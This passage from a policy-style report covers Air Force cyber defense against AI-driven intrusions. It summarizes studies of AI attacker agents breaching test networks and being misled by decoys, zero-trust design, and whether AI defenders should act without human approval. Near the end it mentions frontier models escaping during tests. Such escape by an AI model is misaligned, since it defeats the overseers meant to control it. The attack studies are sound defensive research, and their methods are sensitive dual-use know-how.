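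The public documents of 2026 are more aggressive in tone but give little detail about procedure. The White House's *President Trump’s Cyber Strategy for America* (2026), released on 6 March, promises to use "all instruments of national power" to raise the cost of aggression. TechRadar's *American power will finally stand up in cyberspace* highlights the strategy's promise that the government will not confine its responses to cyberspace. Rudd told senators that the strategy "affords additional operational latitude". However, the Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration’s Cyber Strategy* (2026) found that each of its six pillars mirrors earlier policy. Both claims could be true if the extra latitude comes from classified orders or a greater willingness to approve operations. Sutton's office was still writing the department's own cyber strategy in April.

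Two weeks before Hensley spoke, President Trump signed another memorandum, but it does not provide the authority Hensley would need. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Expands Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) describes a program of cyber operations against foreign criminal organizations, with help from private companies. Its two executive directors come from the Department of Justice and the Department of Homeland Security, not the military. *US memo lets private firms run offensive cyber operations* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that the program also does not cover state-directed hackers. Companies may not retaliate on their own initiative; according to Wiley's analysis, they need the government's express written approval before an operation.

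Hensley may well command the people who carry out a response, but he would be acting on Cyber Command's orders, and an Air Force campaign plan cannot authorize one. If the third line includes attacks, it can only prepare options and explain how to request approval. The command's offensive campaign plan might already do this.

### Wasting an AI agent's time

Most of these methods were developed when attackers were people. Skilled hackers are scarce, so a decoy that keeps one busy for a week uses up time that the attacker cannot easily replace.

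An AI agent's time is much cheaper. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run in the Zero Energy tests cost about $11 an hour, so a decoy that wasted a full day would cost the attacker only about $260 more. The attacker could also start several more agents while the first was stuck. Delay therefore adds little to the cost of an attack, though it is still useful if defenders use the time to find the intruder.

Decoys have a better chance of working if they mislead the agent or expose it. *Perry* (2025), named after a software framework for testing deception, contains an early experiment with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the attacker. The model stole data in 2 of 10 trials without decoys and in none of 30 trials with decoys, across three arrangements. When decoys were present, about 90% of its commands went to fake resources. The samples are small, and even if decoys made no difference, both successes would fall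 among the ten undefended trials about 6% of the time by chance.

*Hacking the Hackers* (2026) summarizes a larger study by the security company Horizon3, which covered 21 models and 10,962 decisions. It found that AI attackers fell for deception more often than humans did. *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers* (hrbrmstr, 2026) reports that the human testers fell for it about 37% of the time. The models also kept acting on traps after labeling them as traps. But the study used questionnaires, and a wrong answer on a questionnaire is not the same as a failure in a live attack.

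Live tests of simple decoys have had mixed results. In *AgentSnare*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had four models attack 15 web applications with known vulnerabilities, giving each model three attempts per application. With no defense, the attacks succeeded in 29 of the 60 pairings of model and application. They also succeeded in 29 when the defenders had planted 13 fixed decoys in advance. Some of these decoys were based on *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, in which Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky designed traps around weaknesses specific to language models. The agents ignored decoys unrelated to their current theory of how to get in, or dropped them after one or two checks.

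Wang and colleagues then tried a system that generates new decoys as the agent explores and keeps them consistent with what the agent has already found. None of the 60 combinations ended in a break-in. Decoys took up about half of the agents' actions, and in 648 of the 724 cases where an agent claimed success, its evidence came from a decoy.

Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, got good results by combining decoys planned in advance with isolation. When a visitor touches a decoy or otherwise gives itself away, the system sends all its later requests to an isolated copy of the application. In tests on 40 applications, break-ins to the real application fell from 26 to 5 when Claude Opus 4.8 was the attacker. They fell from 20 to none when the attacker was ARTEX, a program that criminals and spies have used in real intrusions, although only 31 of the defended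 runs were valid. On 20 new applications that were not used in the design, ARTEX's break-ins fell from 15 to none.

The two studies' results may differ because of what happens after an agent reveals itself. In AgentSnare's fixed-decoy test, the real application stayed reachable, so an agent that abandoned the decoy could return to it. Roh and colleagues removed that option, and ARTEX still found working exploits but used them on the copy. However, they did not test blocking the attacker at the same moment, which might have protected the real application just as well. The copy has the added benefit that the attacker may keep working without realizing anything is wrong.

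### Closing the hole or baiting it

*Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) offers the clearest comparison between deception and ordinary security. A small AI model attacked a mock database that leaked a real access key, and it stole the records in all 20 sessions. When Ghifiardi closed the leak, the model failed in all 20. It also failed in all 20 when Ghifiardi replaced the real key with a fake one, so the bait prevented no more thefts than closing the leak did. But in 19 of those sessions the model tried to use the fake key, which identified it as an attacker and got it cut off.

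In an earlier test, a slightly larger model ignored decoys placed beside a real leak and went straight for the leak, so bait seems to work best where the attacker has to look. Both models were tiny by late-2026 standards, so the exact rates probably would not apply to a frontier model.

Ghifiardi also found that decoys can catch legitimate AI agents, a problem that rarely occurs with human users. In one test, an agent that already had the correct key found the fake one, chose it instead and lost its access. The military is adopting AI agents for its own network operations, so a decoy that catches every agent could interrupt real work. Ghifiardi recommends temporary, limited penalties, such as a 15-minute block, instead of treating every contact with a decoy as proof of an attack.

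### Feeding an agent false information

False information may hinder an attacker more than delay does because it uses up human attention. The operators of the 2025 Chinese espionage campaign already had to check their AI's findings, and planted falsehoods would have given them more to check.

Roh and colleagues measured how often this might happen. ARTEX reported a planted fake secret as genuine in 30 of 120 tasks, and in 20 of those it had not broken into anything. In five cases, the same report correctly called another item a decoy. Claude Opus 4.8 never submitted a planted secret in 80 runs. The two attackers had different instructions and different ways of reporting, so the model may not fully explain the difference. Still, it would be unwise to assume the best models will be fooled as easily as ARTEX was.

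Attackers can also warn their agents about deception. Wang and colleagues tested an agent built to look for signs of it, and the agent still failed to break into any of the 15 applications, compared with three when there was no defense. But it based a smaller share of its success claims on decoy evidence, 77.6% compared with 96.5% for the same underlying model without the warning.

Deception can be cheap for the defender too. Planning the decoys cost Roh and colleagues a median of $2.00 to $2.40 per application. Wang and colleagues estimated that using a frontier model to invent decoys during an attack would cost $0.72 to $3.61 per session. They instead used a small model on a single graphics processor, which protected the applications better than GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper commercial model, did in the same system. These prices don't include the work of making decoys convincing on a real military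 network. All of these live web tests used small, isolated targets, and an old logistics system with thousands of legitimate users would be much harder to copy.

### The argument over deterrence

Supporters of hitting back argue that passive defense lets an attacker try again for almost nothing. If each attempt has a one in a hundred chance of gaining a criminal $100,000, it is worth $1,000 on average. The median run in the Zero Energy tests cost $168, so at that price the criminal should keep trying, and cheap access to attack tools lets others do the same.

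Defenders can make this a bad bet by raising the cost of an attempt above $1,000 or by cutting the chance of success below about one in 600. Patching and internal barriers might achieve the second without any offensive action. Deterrence theorists call that approach deterrence by denial, and they call the threat of retaliation deterrence by punishment. On these numbers, denial is the better approach against criminals, who can usually find an easier victim.

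Making attacks more expensive is less helpful against a state. If China wants to be able to slow an American deployment to the Pacific, a cost of a few thousand dollars per attempt will not deter it. Punishment would have to threaten something its leaders value more, which is also when retaliation becomes most dangerous.

The record so far is compatible with either view. Sutton described China's state-backed hacking as "undeterred" and noted that its groups persisted even after discovery. Supporters of retaliation can argue that the United States has never imposed severe enough consequences, while skeptics can reply that public exposure, takedowns of hijacked devices and years of Cyber Command operations were all attempts to do so. Nobody can observe how much hacking China would have done without those efforts.

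Retaliation also depends on knowing who attacked. ARTEX was an open-source program, first released in July 2026, and Roh and colleagues report that both financially motivated criminals and espionage groups were using it by late August. An investigator who recognizes the tool therefore learns little about who is behind the attack. Rudd told senators that foreign adversaries often work through American-owned networks without the owners' knowledge, so striking the apparent source of an attack could harm another victim.

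Non-state attackers are particularly hard for the military to respond to because they may rent their servers, download their tools and have no territory or government to threaten. They do fear arrest and the loss of their money, but police and financial authorities are better placed than 16th Air Force to impose either. Cyber Command already supports the FBI and the Treasury in this work.

The August memorandum on cybercrime has prompted a similar debate. Harding (2026), in *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime*, sees it as an important signal to adversaries that the United States is hardening its posture, but thinks much depends on how the government carries it out. Gray, an expert quoted in Defense One, calls the policy "strategically sound" but expects more attacks in the short term. Over a longer period, Gray expects adversaries to change tactics, work faster and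 hide better. Crowell's *License to Hack* (2026), a law firm alert, warns that participating companies could themselves face retaliation. These forecasts are about operations against criminals, who have fewer ways to respond than a state does.

An adversary may also misread a limited response. As with Volt Typhoon, access for spying can look much like access for sabotage. Chinese defenders who found American hackers in a power company or a military network would be just as unsure what the hackers were there to do, even if they had come only to disable a server that was attacking the Air Force.

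## Defensive architecture: limiting what an intruder can reach

Under the fourth line of effort, the Air Force assumes that some intruders will get in and arranges its networks so that an intruder can reach very little. This works without identifying the intruder, so it avoids the attribution problem that makes retaliation difficult. Breaking Defense described the aim as verifying users properly and keeping an adversary already inside from getting where they want to go, "even if it's an AI agent".

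Guzman lists zero trust; identity, credential and access management (ICAM); multifactor authentication; and microsegmentation. Zero trust is the principle, and the other three are ways of putting it into practice.

### Following one request

In an older network, anyone who gets past the perimeter defenses can reach most of the systems inside. Zero trust requires a separate access check for each system.

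Identity, credential, and access management (ICAM) keeps track of who each user is, which card or key proves it, and what that person may use. Multifactor authentication requires two different kinds of proof, such as a card and a PIN, so a stolen password is not enough to log in. Microsegmentation divides the network into small zones and lets traffic cross between them only where a rule permits it.

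The Air Force has not published its detailed design, so this invented example follows the usual pattern. A sergeant in a maintenance squadron wants to order a wheel for a tanker aircraft through a logistics server at another base.

| Check | System that makes it | On refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Is this the sergeant? | The identity system, using a smart card and a PIN | The login fails, and repeated failures lock the card |
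| Is the laptop safe to use? | Device management software, which looks for recent patches | The laptop can contact only a repair server |
| May the laptop's zone contact the server's zone? | A firewall between the zones | The connection never opens |
| May this person order parts? | A policy server decides, and a gate in front of the logistics server (a "policy enforcement point") carries out the decision | The gate blocks the request and records it |
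| Which orders may the sergeant see? | The logistics program | Other squadrons' orders stay hidden |

The checks continue after the sergeant logs in. If the laptop starts contacting dozens of unfamiliar machines half an hour later, the policy server can withdraw its access mid-session.

An intruder who has only the sergeant's password fails the first check. One who has taken over the laptop while the sergeant is logged in will probably pass all five checks and can order as many wheels as the sergeant can. But the same intruder cannot open the payroll system or a satellite control network, because the sergeant has no access to either.

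Lt. Gen. Paul Stanton, who heads both the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) and the department's Cyber Defense Command, described a military version of this in November 2026 (Harper 2026, *DISA boss highlights need for training, standardization to prepare for new era*). An Army corps commander may accept risky data inside the corps' own area. Before that data enters SIPRNet, the military's secret-level network, it must pass through a security appliance so that the commander's decision does not endanger everyone else.

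### Fifty zones of twenty

In an open network of 1,000 machines, an intruder on one machine can try to contact the other 999. If the Air Force divides the network into 50 zones of 20 machines and blocks all traffic between zones, the intruder can try to contact only 19, or about 2% as many.

No working network can block all traffic between zones, though. Suppose every machine also needs three shared servers outside its zone, for email, logins and updates. The intruder can then contact 22 machines, and the three servers are the best targets on the network because every zone connects to them.

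An intruder can also move through permitted connections. Suppose each of the 50 zones may connect to two others. The intruder can reach two new zones in one crossing and up to four more in a second. If the paths overlap little, five crossings are enough to reach any zone. The zones therefore limit where the intruder can go next much more than where the intruder could eventually go.

But an intruder has to succeed at every crossing. Someone with a 50% chance at each boundary has a 3% chance of crossing five (0.5⁵). If the chance at each boundary rises to 80%, the chance of crossing all five rises to 33%. A moderate improvement at single steps therefore makes an attacker about ten times as likely to get through, which is a reason to worry about each new generation of AI models even when the barriers are sound.

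### What defeats the design

Stealing an administrator's login is the most direct way around the zones. The account that installs updates on all 1,000 machines needs permission to cross every boundary, so an intruder who takes it over can again contact the other 999. Organizations reduce this risk by making administrators work from dedicated computers, splitting the network among several accounts, or granting the broadest powers for only an hour or so.

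A flaw in the identity system can be worse, since the other checks rely on it. DISA is planning a new identity system for the whole department and calls it the "foundational gateway that governs all downstream security decisions" (Mitchell (2026), in *DISA shops for modernized identity prototype to support shift to zero-trust security*). If an intruder can get such a gateway to issue a valid login in a general's name, the downstream checks will let the intruder through even when they work as designed.

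The Air Force may have suffered a related failure. In late November 2026, Reuters reported that hackers had breached Cloud One, the service's main cloud platform, which runs scores of applications for tasks such as pay, maintenance and logistics (AsiaOne's *Hackers breach US Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform* (2026)). One anonymous source said the hackers had used a software flaw to reach the control plane, the layer from which administrators run the platform. If that is right, barriers between the applications would have offered little protection, because whoever controls that layer may be able to change the barriers.

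Reuters could not identify the hackers behind the Cloud One breach or the flaw they used, or establish whether they had stolen any data, and it did not report that they had used AI. The Air Force would not comment. Two of the Reuters sources said people upgrading the system discovered the intrusion, so monitoring may have missed it. The discovery led to a block on updates to applications already on the platform, so personnel could not fix newly disclosed vulnerabilities. Experts quoted in *US Air Force cloud breach underscores risks ahead of 2027 zero trust* (Bernstein, 2026) said the breach indicates that zero trust is "a moving target, not an end state".

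Overly broad permissions are probably a more common problem. People change jobs and keep their old access, or an office opens a folder to the whole base because that is quicker than listing everyone who needs it. Checking identities doesn't keep these people out, because the rules allow them in. In 2025 the Air Force investigated a possible exposure of private information on its internal SharePoint sites and cited permissions as an issue in its own email about the incident, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Investigating Privacy Compromise on SharePoint Sites*.

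### Where speed helps an AI agent

These barriers should stop an AI agent for the same reason they stop a person. If no rule lets one zone connect to another, the agent's attempts will fail however fast or often it tries. An agent that has learned a PIN still cannot log in without the card. An ordinary rule of this kind stopped part of the AI-assisted ransomware attack that Unit 42 investigated.

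An AI agent's speed helps an intruder when the network allows some of the agent's attempts. A large network has thousands of permitted connections, and an agent can record all of them and work out which combinations lead somewhere useful. A human hacker would find this tedious and skip most of it. If the agent finds 300 passwords in stolen files, it can try each one wherever the login system accepts a password alone, while a person would probably try only the most promising few.

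Agents are also good at spotting configuration errors. In an experiment by AISI, an AI model found a path of five independent steps through a misconfigured system. AISI's engineers could follow the path once they saw it, but called it "unintuitive" and thought a routine review would probably have missed it. Every model in the experiment found something worth patching. The Air Force could run the same kind of search on its own networks, with the advantage of starting from the full list of rules.

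Persistence helps an agent only while nobody reacts. Suppose each attempt on a boundary has a 10% chance of success. An agent that makes 20 attempts will get through at least once 88% of the time. Now suppose each attempt also has a 5% chance of triggering an alert that gets the agent removed before it succeeds. Its overall chance of success falls to about 63%, or to about 29% if the chance of such an alert is 20%. This calculation treats the attempts as independent, which overstates the agent's chances, since a boundary with no flaw will refuse it every time. Zero trust should make such alerts easier to produce, because every refusal leaves a record, but a person or an automated system still has to act on them.

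### Tests against divided networks

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the most detailed public tests. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 an hour to attack simulated networks and counted the "flags" (markers planted on the machines) it captured. They compared defenses on two networks, the larger of which had 30 machines in four subnets (sections of a network), including ten web servers, ten employees' computers and ten databases.

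With no defender, the agent captured 20 of the 30 flags. All ten web servers had the same vulnerability and stored keys that let the agent cross the first internal boundary to the employees' computers, where a default password gave it full control. It never reached the databases behind the second boundary because it did not find the one open connection into their subnet. That boundary held by luck, since nothing would have blocked the agent if it had found the connection.

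The researchers then added defenders, which were also AI agents. A defender on only one machine made almost no difference. The attacker still captured 18, 20 or 21 flags, depending on which machine had the defender, usually by going through another machine with the same weakness. When defenders hardened all 30 machines, the attacker captured none. A single defender with control over every machine did this for $1.31, while 30 separate defenders cost $63.

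The defenders achieved this impressive result by having every machine refuse almost all incoming traffic, in effect putting each machine in its own zone. The study scored them on the flags they protected, not on whether the servers remained usable, which matters because a logistics server is useless to the Air Force if nobody can reach it. In one of the single-machine tests, the defender locked itself out by blocking all traffic before it had written any exceptions.

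Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also used a professional exercise that simulated a company network with seven segments. The segments alone did not stop the attacking agent, which took over 11 of 13 machines when nobody defended them. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the defender, the attacker compromised 45% fewer machines and progressed at a third of the speed. A smaller defending model detected the attack ten times sooner than Claude, but it failed to change the stolen passwords and locked itself out. The attacker again took over 11 machines. Both defenders had a 30-minute head start and administrator passwords for the whole network. Most of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which has an interest in the success of AI defenders.

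AISI's Zero Energy range is a harder test and probably closer to what the Air Force wants to build. According to Zorz, it had separate administrative domains for corporate, management and research systems, along with single sign-on, a dedicated workstation for administrators, and signed or encrypted internal traffic. Both Astra models still solved it in every completed run, though nobody was responding to their attacks.

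A router configuration error in that test let the models pass off their own connections as internal ones and reach protected services without first taking over the outer machines. Because one of the barriers was not working, the result is weaker evidence against internal barriers than it first appears. The Air Force could make similar mistakes, since it has far more routers to configure, and specialists who spent months on a small, tidy network with no real users still left a gap that mattered.

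*AgentCyberRange*, an earlier study published in June 2026 by the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab, was more encouraging for defenders. It found that AI attackers could move through company-style internal networks and sometimes altered their attack code to get past the defenses on individual machines. But they missed hidden ways in, performed very differently between runs, and struggled with long sequences of steps after breaking in. They also left warning signs when the network was defended. The Astra models' consistency in Zero Energy suggests that the best AI attackers have since largely overcome the unreliability. They may still leave warning signs, given that GPT-6 Astra barely improved on its predecessor at evading detection in Irregular's tests.

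None of these tests ran the same attack on an open network and on a segmented version of it, so the value of microsegmentation alone against an AI attacker is still inferred rather than measured. The 50-zone calculation is only as accurate as its assumptions.

### The September 2027 deadline

The Pentagon set the Air Force's zero trust deadline before anyone at 16th Air Force spoke publicly about frontier AI. The department's 2022 zero trust strategy lists 152 activities, and the department expects to complete 91 of them by the end of fiscal year 2027, on 30 September 2027 (U.S. Army's *'Zero Trust' architecture could prevent adversary data theft, protect warfighters*). The activities range from making an inventory of users to dividing the network into zones. The 91 make up the "target level", which the Department of Defense described as the "required minimum" for protecting its data and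 systems. The other 61 belong to an advanced level that only some systems, such as those most important to national security, may have to reach.

In July 2025 the Air Force created an office to manage its share of this work and named its first chief zero trust officer, according to Defense-Aerospace's *Air Force Establishes Zero Trust Portfolio Management Office* (2025). The office controls timelines and budgets and approves projects. All Air Force commands must use a shared architecture that assumes intruders are already inside. Hensley told the 2025 panel that several headquarters offices were working on zero trust along with his own (AFA).

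The Air Force has not published how many of the 91 activities it has finished. The count would measure progress only roughly, because listing user accounts and fully dividing a network each count as one activity.

Progress across the department appears uneven. Jeanette Duncan, the chief information officer of a defense agency that handles security clearances, said in March 2026 that "not everybody moved out at the same rate" (MeriTalk). The obstacles she described include her agency's roughly 1.4 million unique logins and its many kinds of users, among them retirees, family members and new recruits who cannot use the department's standard access card.

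The identity system looks especially late. In 2025 the Pentagon made DISA responsible for providing one for the whole department, up to the secret level, by September 2027. DISA did not ask companies for a prototype until 6 November 2026, with proposals due by 30 November. That leaves ten months to choose a design, build it and move users over. Mitchell reports that the existing system has fragmented identity records and severe delays when users cross from one service's systems to another's. Its older methods of granting access also cannot reassess a user's attributes as circumstances change, which affects the fourth check in the sergeant's example because the policy server would not receive the updated information. The department could still meet the deadline with the old system in place, but the protection would be weaker than planned.

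Stanton also called operating a zero trust network "non-trivial" and said it was "a dream" to expect a combatant command to manage one in a fight without proper training. The AI defender that locked itself out of its own server is a small example of what can go wrong. He wants software to make configuration changes automatically, but warned that this will be impossible until the department makes its networks simpler and more uniform.

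Civilian agencies offer a rough comparison. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. Its report *Agencies Need to Fully Address Federal Guidance* (2026) found that the zero trust plans of 17 of 22 civilian agencies did not fully address federal guidance as of August 2026. Officials blamed shortages of staff and money, among other things. The audit did not cover the military, and it assessed the agencies' plans rather than their networks, so it does not show how well protected the agencies are.

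### Fuel pumps and old aircraft

The 2027 deadline applies to ordinary information technology (IT). For operational technology (OT), the department has published a separate list of zero trust activities and outcomes, and its zero trust office gives a "notional" target date of fiscal year 2030 (Resnick (2025), in *Zero Trust Sprint Update*). The advanced level is due in 2032 for IT and, again notionally, in 2033 for OT. The same slides list weapon systems among the environments that need protection, but the schedule has no separate entry for them. A base's fuel pumps may therefore be protected three years later than its office computers, even though a mission can depend more on the pumps.

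Part of the reason is that many controllers date from a time when engineers assumed that anyone who could send a command had a right to. A pump controller of this kind closes a valve when instructed to, without checking who sent the instruction. It may not have enough memory or processing power to check a digital certificate or encrypt its traffic. The operators may also share one login because the control room operates around the clock.

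Wrongly refusing a request is also riskier on machinery. The sergeant can phone someone if the network wrongly refuses the order for a wheel, but people could get hurt if it blocks an operator from shutting off a leaking fuel line. Engineers therefore need a way to override the checks in an emergency, which an intruder could also try to use.

Safety testing can also slow changes to weapon systems. Changing an aircraft's software can require new tests to confirm that the aircraft still flies and fights as it should, so even a simple login check could take far longer to add than on an office computer. When the manufacturer has ended support, as with the equipment in Hensley's $9 billion backlog, there may be nobody left to write the change.

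For both kinds of equipment, the practical solution is usually to leave the old machine unchanged and put a modern gateway in front of it. The gateway checks the operator's identity and allows only the few commands the machine needs. The Air Force can add this form of microsegmentation without rewriting the controller's software. But the machine itself still accepts commands without checking who sent them. If a technician plugs an infected laptop directly into the pump's controller, the laptop bypasses the gateway and can operate the pump.

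## Whether the defenders can respond fast enough

Barriers inside a network slow an intruder down, but somebody still has to notice the intruder and cut off the access. Hensley's standard for this, as Guzman quotes it, is that the Air Force must field defenses that "move just as fast" as AI-enabled attacks. Taken literally, that asks for more than the Air Force needs. An AI agent may make several requests a second, and no defender has to match it action for action. The defenders only have to finish first:

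*detection time + decision time + containment time < time the attacker needs to reach the goal*

The clock starts for both sides when the intruder enters the network. Detection ends when a sensor raises an alert. Decision covers analyzing that alert and approving a response, and containment means cutting the intruder off.

### A 60-minute attack

In a hypothetical case, an AI agent enters a logistics network with a stolen password and needs 60 minutes to reach and wipe the database that schedules tanker flights. A sensor raises an alert after 5 minutes. An analyst takes 40 minutes to confirm that the intrusion is real, and the officer with authority to disconnect the server takes another 30 to approve it. Disconnecting the server takes 5 more minutes, so it goes offline 80 minutes after the intrusion began, 20 minutes after the database was wiped.

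| Step | Slow procedure (minutes) | Fast procedure (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 5 | 5 |
| Human analysis | 40 | 10 |
| Approval | 30 | 0 (given in advance) |
| Containment | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 80 | 20 |

With the slow procedure, the defenders disconnect the server 20 minutes after the agent has wiped the database. With the fast one, they disconnect it with 40 minutes to spare. Either change alone would have saved the database by cutting the response time to 50 minutes, but stopping a 30-minute attack would require both.

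Most complete intrusions that investigators have timed took hours or days, so 60 minutes is a demanding test for now. The fastest known takeover, of a cloud system whose owner had left credentials exposed, took under ten minutes. Neither the fast procedure nor one with no human in it would be quick enough to stop that, because detection and containment alone take ten minutes.

The fast procedure also assumes that an analyst is free. Suppose the attacker runs five agents against five servers at once, and one analyst handles the alerts in turn. The analyst takes 40 minutes to deal with the first four alerts. The fast procedure takes another 20, so the defenders disconnect the fifth server after 60 minutes, just as the agent finishes. The attacker can add more agents at little cost, but the defenders need another trained person to keep up.

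Defenders can also respond in time by slowing the attack. If internal barriers double the attack time to 120 minutes, even the slow procedure is fast enough. This is a good reason to treat the plan's fourth line of effort as part of the response, especially since blocking connections doesn't take up an analyst's time.

The 5 minutes for detection is the most optimistic number in the example. Volt Typhoon spent about 300 days inside the small utility in Massachusetts, and saving an hour on analysis and approval would have made no difference. The Air Force's own times are not public, so outsiders can't tell which column of the table is closer to its performance.

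### One false alarm in 10,000

The most obvious way to save time is to let software disconnect machines without human approval. Suppose such software handles a million alerts a day, fewer than half the number Hensley gave in 2024, and wrongly disconnects a system once in every 10,000 alerts. Even at that low error rate, it would disconnect 100 working systems a day, or about one every 14 minutes. Many would be office computers whose users could wait, but some might be in use on a mission, such as the controller of a fuel pump while ground staff are filling a tanker.

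Real intrusions are also much rarer than alerts, so a larger share of disconnections would be mistaken than the error rate suggests. If ten of the million alerts came from real intruders and the software caught all ten, it would disconnect about 110 systems that day, and only one in eleven would have an intruder. Operators who saw this would probably start switching the software off.

Defensive software also tends to make the same mistake many times at once, which the average doesn't show. If a routine update makes 5,000 computers contact an unfamiliar server on the same morning, the software could disconnect all of them within minutes. Human analysts make mistakes too, but more slowly, and one of them might phone the office that sent out the update.

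The Air Force could reduce the damage by allowing automatic disconnection only where a mistake would do little harm, which excludes the fuel pump, and by keeping each disconnection short. If 100 systems each stay offline for an eight-hour shift, the Air Force loses 800 hours of use a day. If a person reviews each case within ten minutes and restores the systems disconnected by mistake, it loses about 17 hours. The Air Force would need enough people to review cases that quickly.

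### What the plan automates

No public source names an AI tool that the Air Force uses to detect or contain intruders under this plan. The two accounts of the speech describe people doing the monitoring and hunting. According to Breaking Defense, Hensley said of frontier models that "we are doing things to secure ourselves against those", but neither account gives details.

The command has wanted such tools for some time. *Air Force’s information warfare hub seeks high-tech sensors, AI tools* (Albon, 2024) reported that 16th Air Force had spent the previous year building up its sensors and AI. *How the Air Force Is Deploying AI* (Collins, 2026) lists cybersecurity among the service's uses of AI and mentions zero trust in particular.

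Some of the plan must be automatic even without AI, such as the firewalls between zones and the lock on a smart card. These refuse access under rules approved beforehand, so nobody has to approve each refusal. The command may also have AI tools that it keeps secret so that attackers don't know which ones to study. But Hensley publicly asked for defenses that move as fast as the attacks, and the public record contains no evidence that he has them.

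### The Army's AI agents

The Army has been much more open. In April 2026, Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, who heads US Army Cyber Command, set up Task Force Lexington, a unit of about ten people that builds and trains AI agents for network operations. AFCEA's *The 'Delicate Dance' of Balancing Speed, Scale and Risk in Agentic AI* (2026) describes how the task force works. Each agent gets an existing human job, such as host analyst or data engineer, and a matching qualification record. After training to the human standard, the agent goes on a mission while a person watches, and the task force corrects its mistakes. By August the command had 17 "agentic mission elements", apparently teams of such agents, and a red team of agents to test its defenses by attacking them.

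In October, Eubank said the task force had "mapped out" an entire cyber protection team of agents, including network analysts and analytic support. This is not yet a team that can defend the Army's network on its own. *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* reports that the task force has built agents for those roles, trained them and run them in a sandbox (an isolated test environment), and has let agents onto the Army's real network "over time". Eubank treats them as beginners who are "only allowed to do so much", and the command loosens the restrictions as they learn. He said that, so far, none had strayed.

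*US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (Ceder, 2026) reports that a governance board inside the command decides which tasks an agent may eventually do unsupervised. For now, Eubank said, all work is "safeguarded human-in-the-loop", meaning a person takes part before anything final happens.

Eubank claims that an agent could finish in two days what took an analytics support officer six months, a speedup of about 90 times. With the same speedup, analysis in the 60-minute case would fall from 40 minutes to under half a minute. Approval would still take 30 minutes, and the total would be a little over 40. That is fast enough for this attack, but about three-quarters of that time would be spent waiting for approval. This estimate is also optimistic, because six months of staff work may have little in common with a single urgent alert, and Ceder does not report how good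 the results were.

The Army's other tools also speed up analysis and leave the decision to people. *Speed as a Weapon* (Garrett, 2026), an article published by the command itself, describes NimbusAI, which searches the Army's store of network data for threats, and GuardianGPT, which lets soldiers ask about that data in ordinary language. Capt. Ryan Brown, who works on the platform, said soldiers used to dig through data to find a threat, but now assess one the software has found and decide how to intercept it. He also said the tool lets one analyst "act as many", which would help with the queue of five simultaneous intrusions. Garrett gives no measurements for either claim.

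A larger program, Project Griffin, is meant to produce a collection of agents to defend Army networks. More than 100 companies submitted proposals, and by mid-October the Army had chosen two but had not yet named them.

Eubank's task force is sharing its tools with the department's Cyber Defense Command, whose responsibilities include Hensley's networks, so some of them could reach the Air Force. There is no public evidence that 16th Air Force has adopted any of them.

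### Cyber Command's $138 million request

US Cyber Command has asked Congress for $138 million for its AI for Cyber Operations program in fiscal 2027, nearly 28 times the $5 million requested for fiscal 2026, according to Breaking Defense's *CYBERCOM requests 2,660 percent increase in AI for cyber operations* (2026). The command expects to spend less after that, with $124 million in 2028, $50 million in 2029 and $47 million in 2030.

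The jump from $5 million to $138 million is less dramatic than it looks, because the $5 million was only a start. Cyber Command moved it out of its operating budget to begin testing commercial AI and to set standards for its data, according to MeriTalk. Separately, *DOD gets millions for cyber capabilities under GOP reconciliation package* reports that the Republican domestic policy law of 2025 provided $250 million for AI at Cyber Command. That one-off sum exceeds the two annual requests combined. The $138 million is also only about 0.7% of the nearly $20.5 billion that, according to MeriTalk, the department plans to spend on all its cyberspace activities in fiscal 2027.

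Only part of the money would speed up defense. Cyber Command wants to copy its AI task force across the organization, provide language models at several classification levels, and add AI to its training courses. For defense, it plans to automate the use of intelligence, analyze malware faster for hunt forward missions, and standardize reports. It would also use some of the money to help its hackers choose targets and plan attacks. Breaking Defense's summary doesn't separate offensive from defensive spending or give the Air Force's share.

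Congress had not decided on the $138 million request by late November, almost two months into the fiscal year. In August, McDougall (2026) reported in *How Congress is reshaping the administration's FY27 budget* that three of the four main House and Senate committees had marked up the defense proposal. The fourth, the Senate Appropriations Committee, had still not marked up its draft, *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026), in mid-November. On 23 November, Beinart (2026) reported in *Coons* that lawmakers still had to settle the year's appropriations.

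More money may not help quickly, even if Congress grants it in full. *Cyber Command turns to veteran of intelligence agencies for top AI role* (Matishak, 2026) quotes an unnamed official at the command who said everyone there was doing "their own 'home brew' thing" with AI. Several sources wanted the new chief AI officer, Ronzelle Green, to bring these projects together. Tools built separately may not share data well, and passing an alert between them could use up the minutes each tool saves.

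### Should a person approve each response?

The argument against requiring human approval is that it is too slow. Cyber Command argued in its budget documents that it must respond to threats "faster than human operators alone can achieve". Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, put the general view bluntly in July 2026 when comparing machines with human operators, though he was not talking about network defense: "Let the AI do it" (Stassis (2026), in *‘Let the AI do it’*).

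Barrett (2026), in *‘It’s not science fiction’*, reports that panelists at the Air & Space Forces Association's September 2026 conference worried about fast, reckless enemy AI agents that work under less oversight than American ones. Michael Hiatt, the chief technology officer of the weapons company Epirus, expected people to start "in the loop" of a counter-drone system and end up outside it. He thought the hard part was building trust, since an operator may have only seconds to act.

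The comparison with drones is a weaker argument for automation than it first appears, because software that defends a network is more likely to act against the wrong target. An intruder with a valid password looks like an employee, whereas a swarm of drones approaching a base at speed is fairly easy to recognize as an attack.

Eubank takes the other position. In August he said that humans were responsible for all risk and that his command had not "turned any agents loose" to accept risk for themselves. He called balancing speed and risk a "delicate dance" because agents move so much faster than people. He was speaking after frontier models had escaped during tests that summer. An agent defending a network needs wide access to it, so if it went wrong, it could do damage before its supervisors could react.

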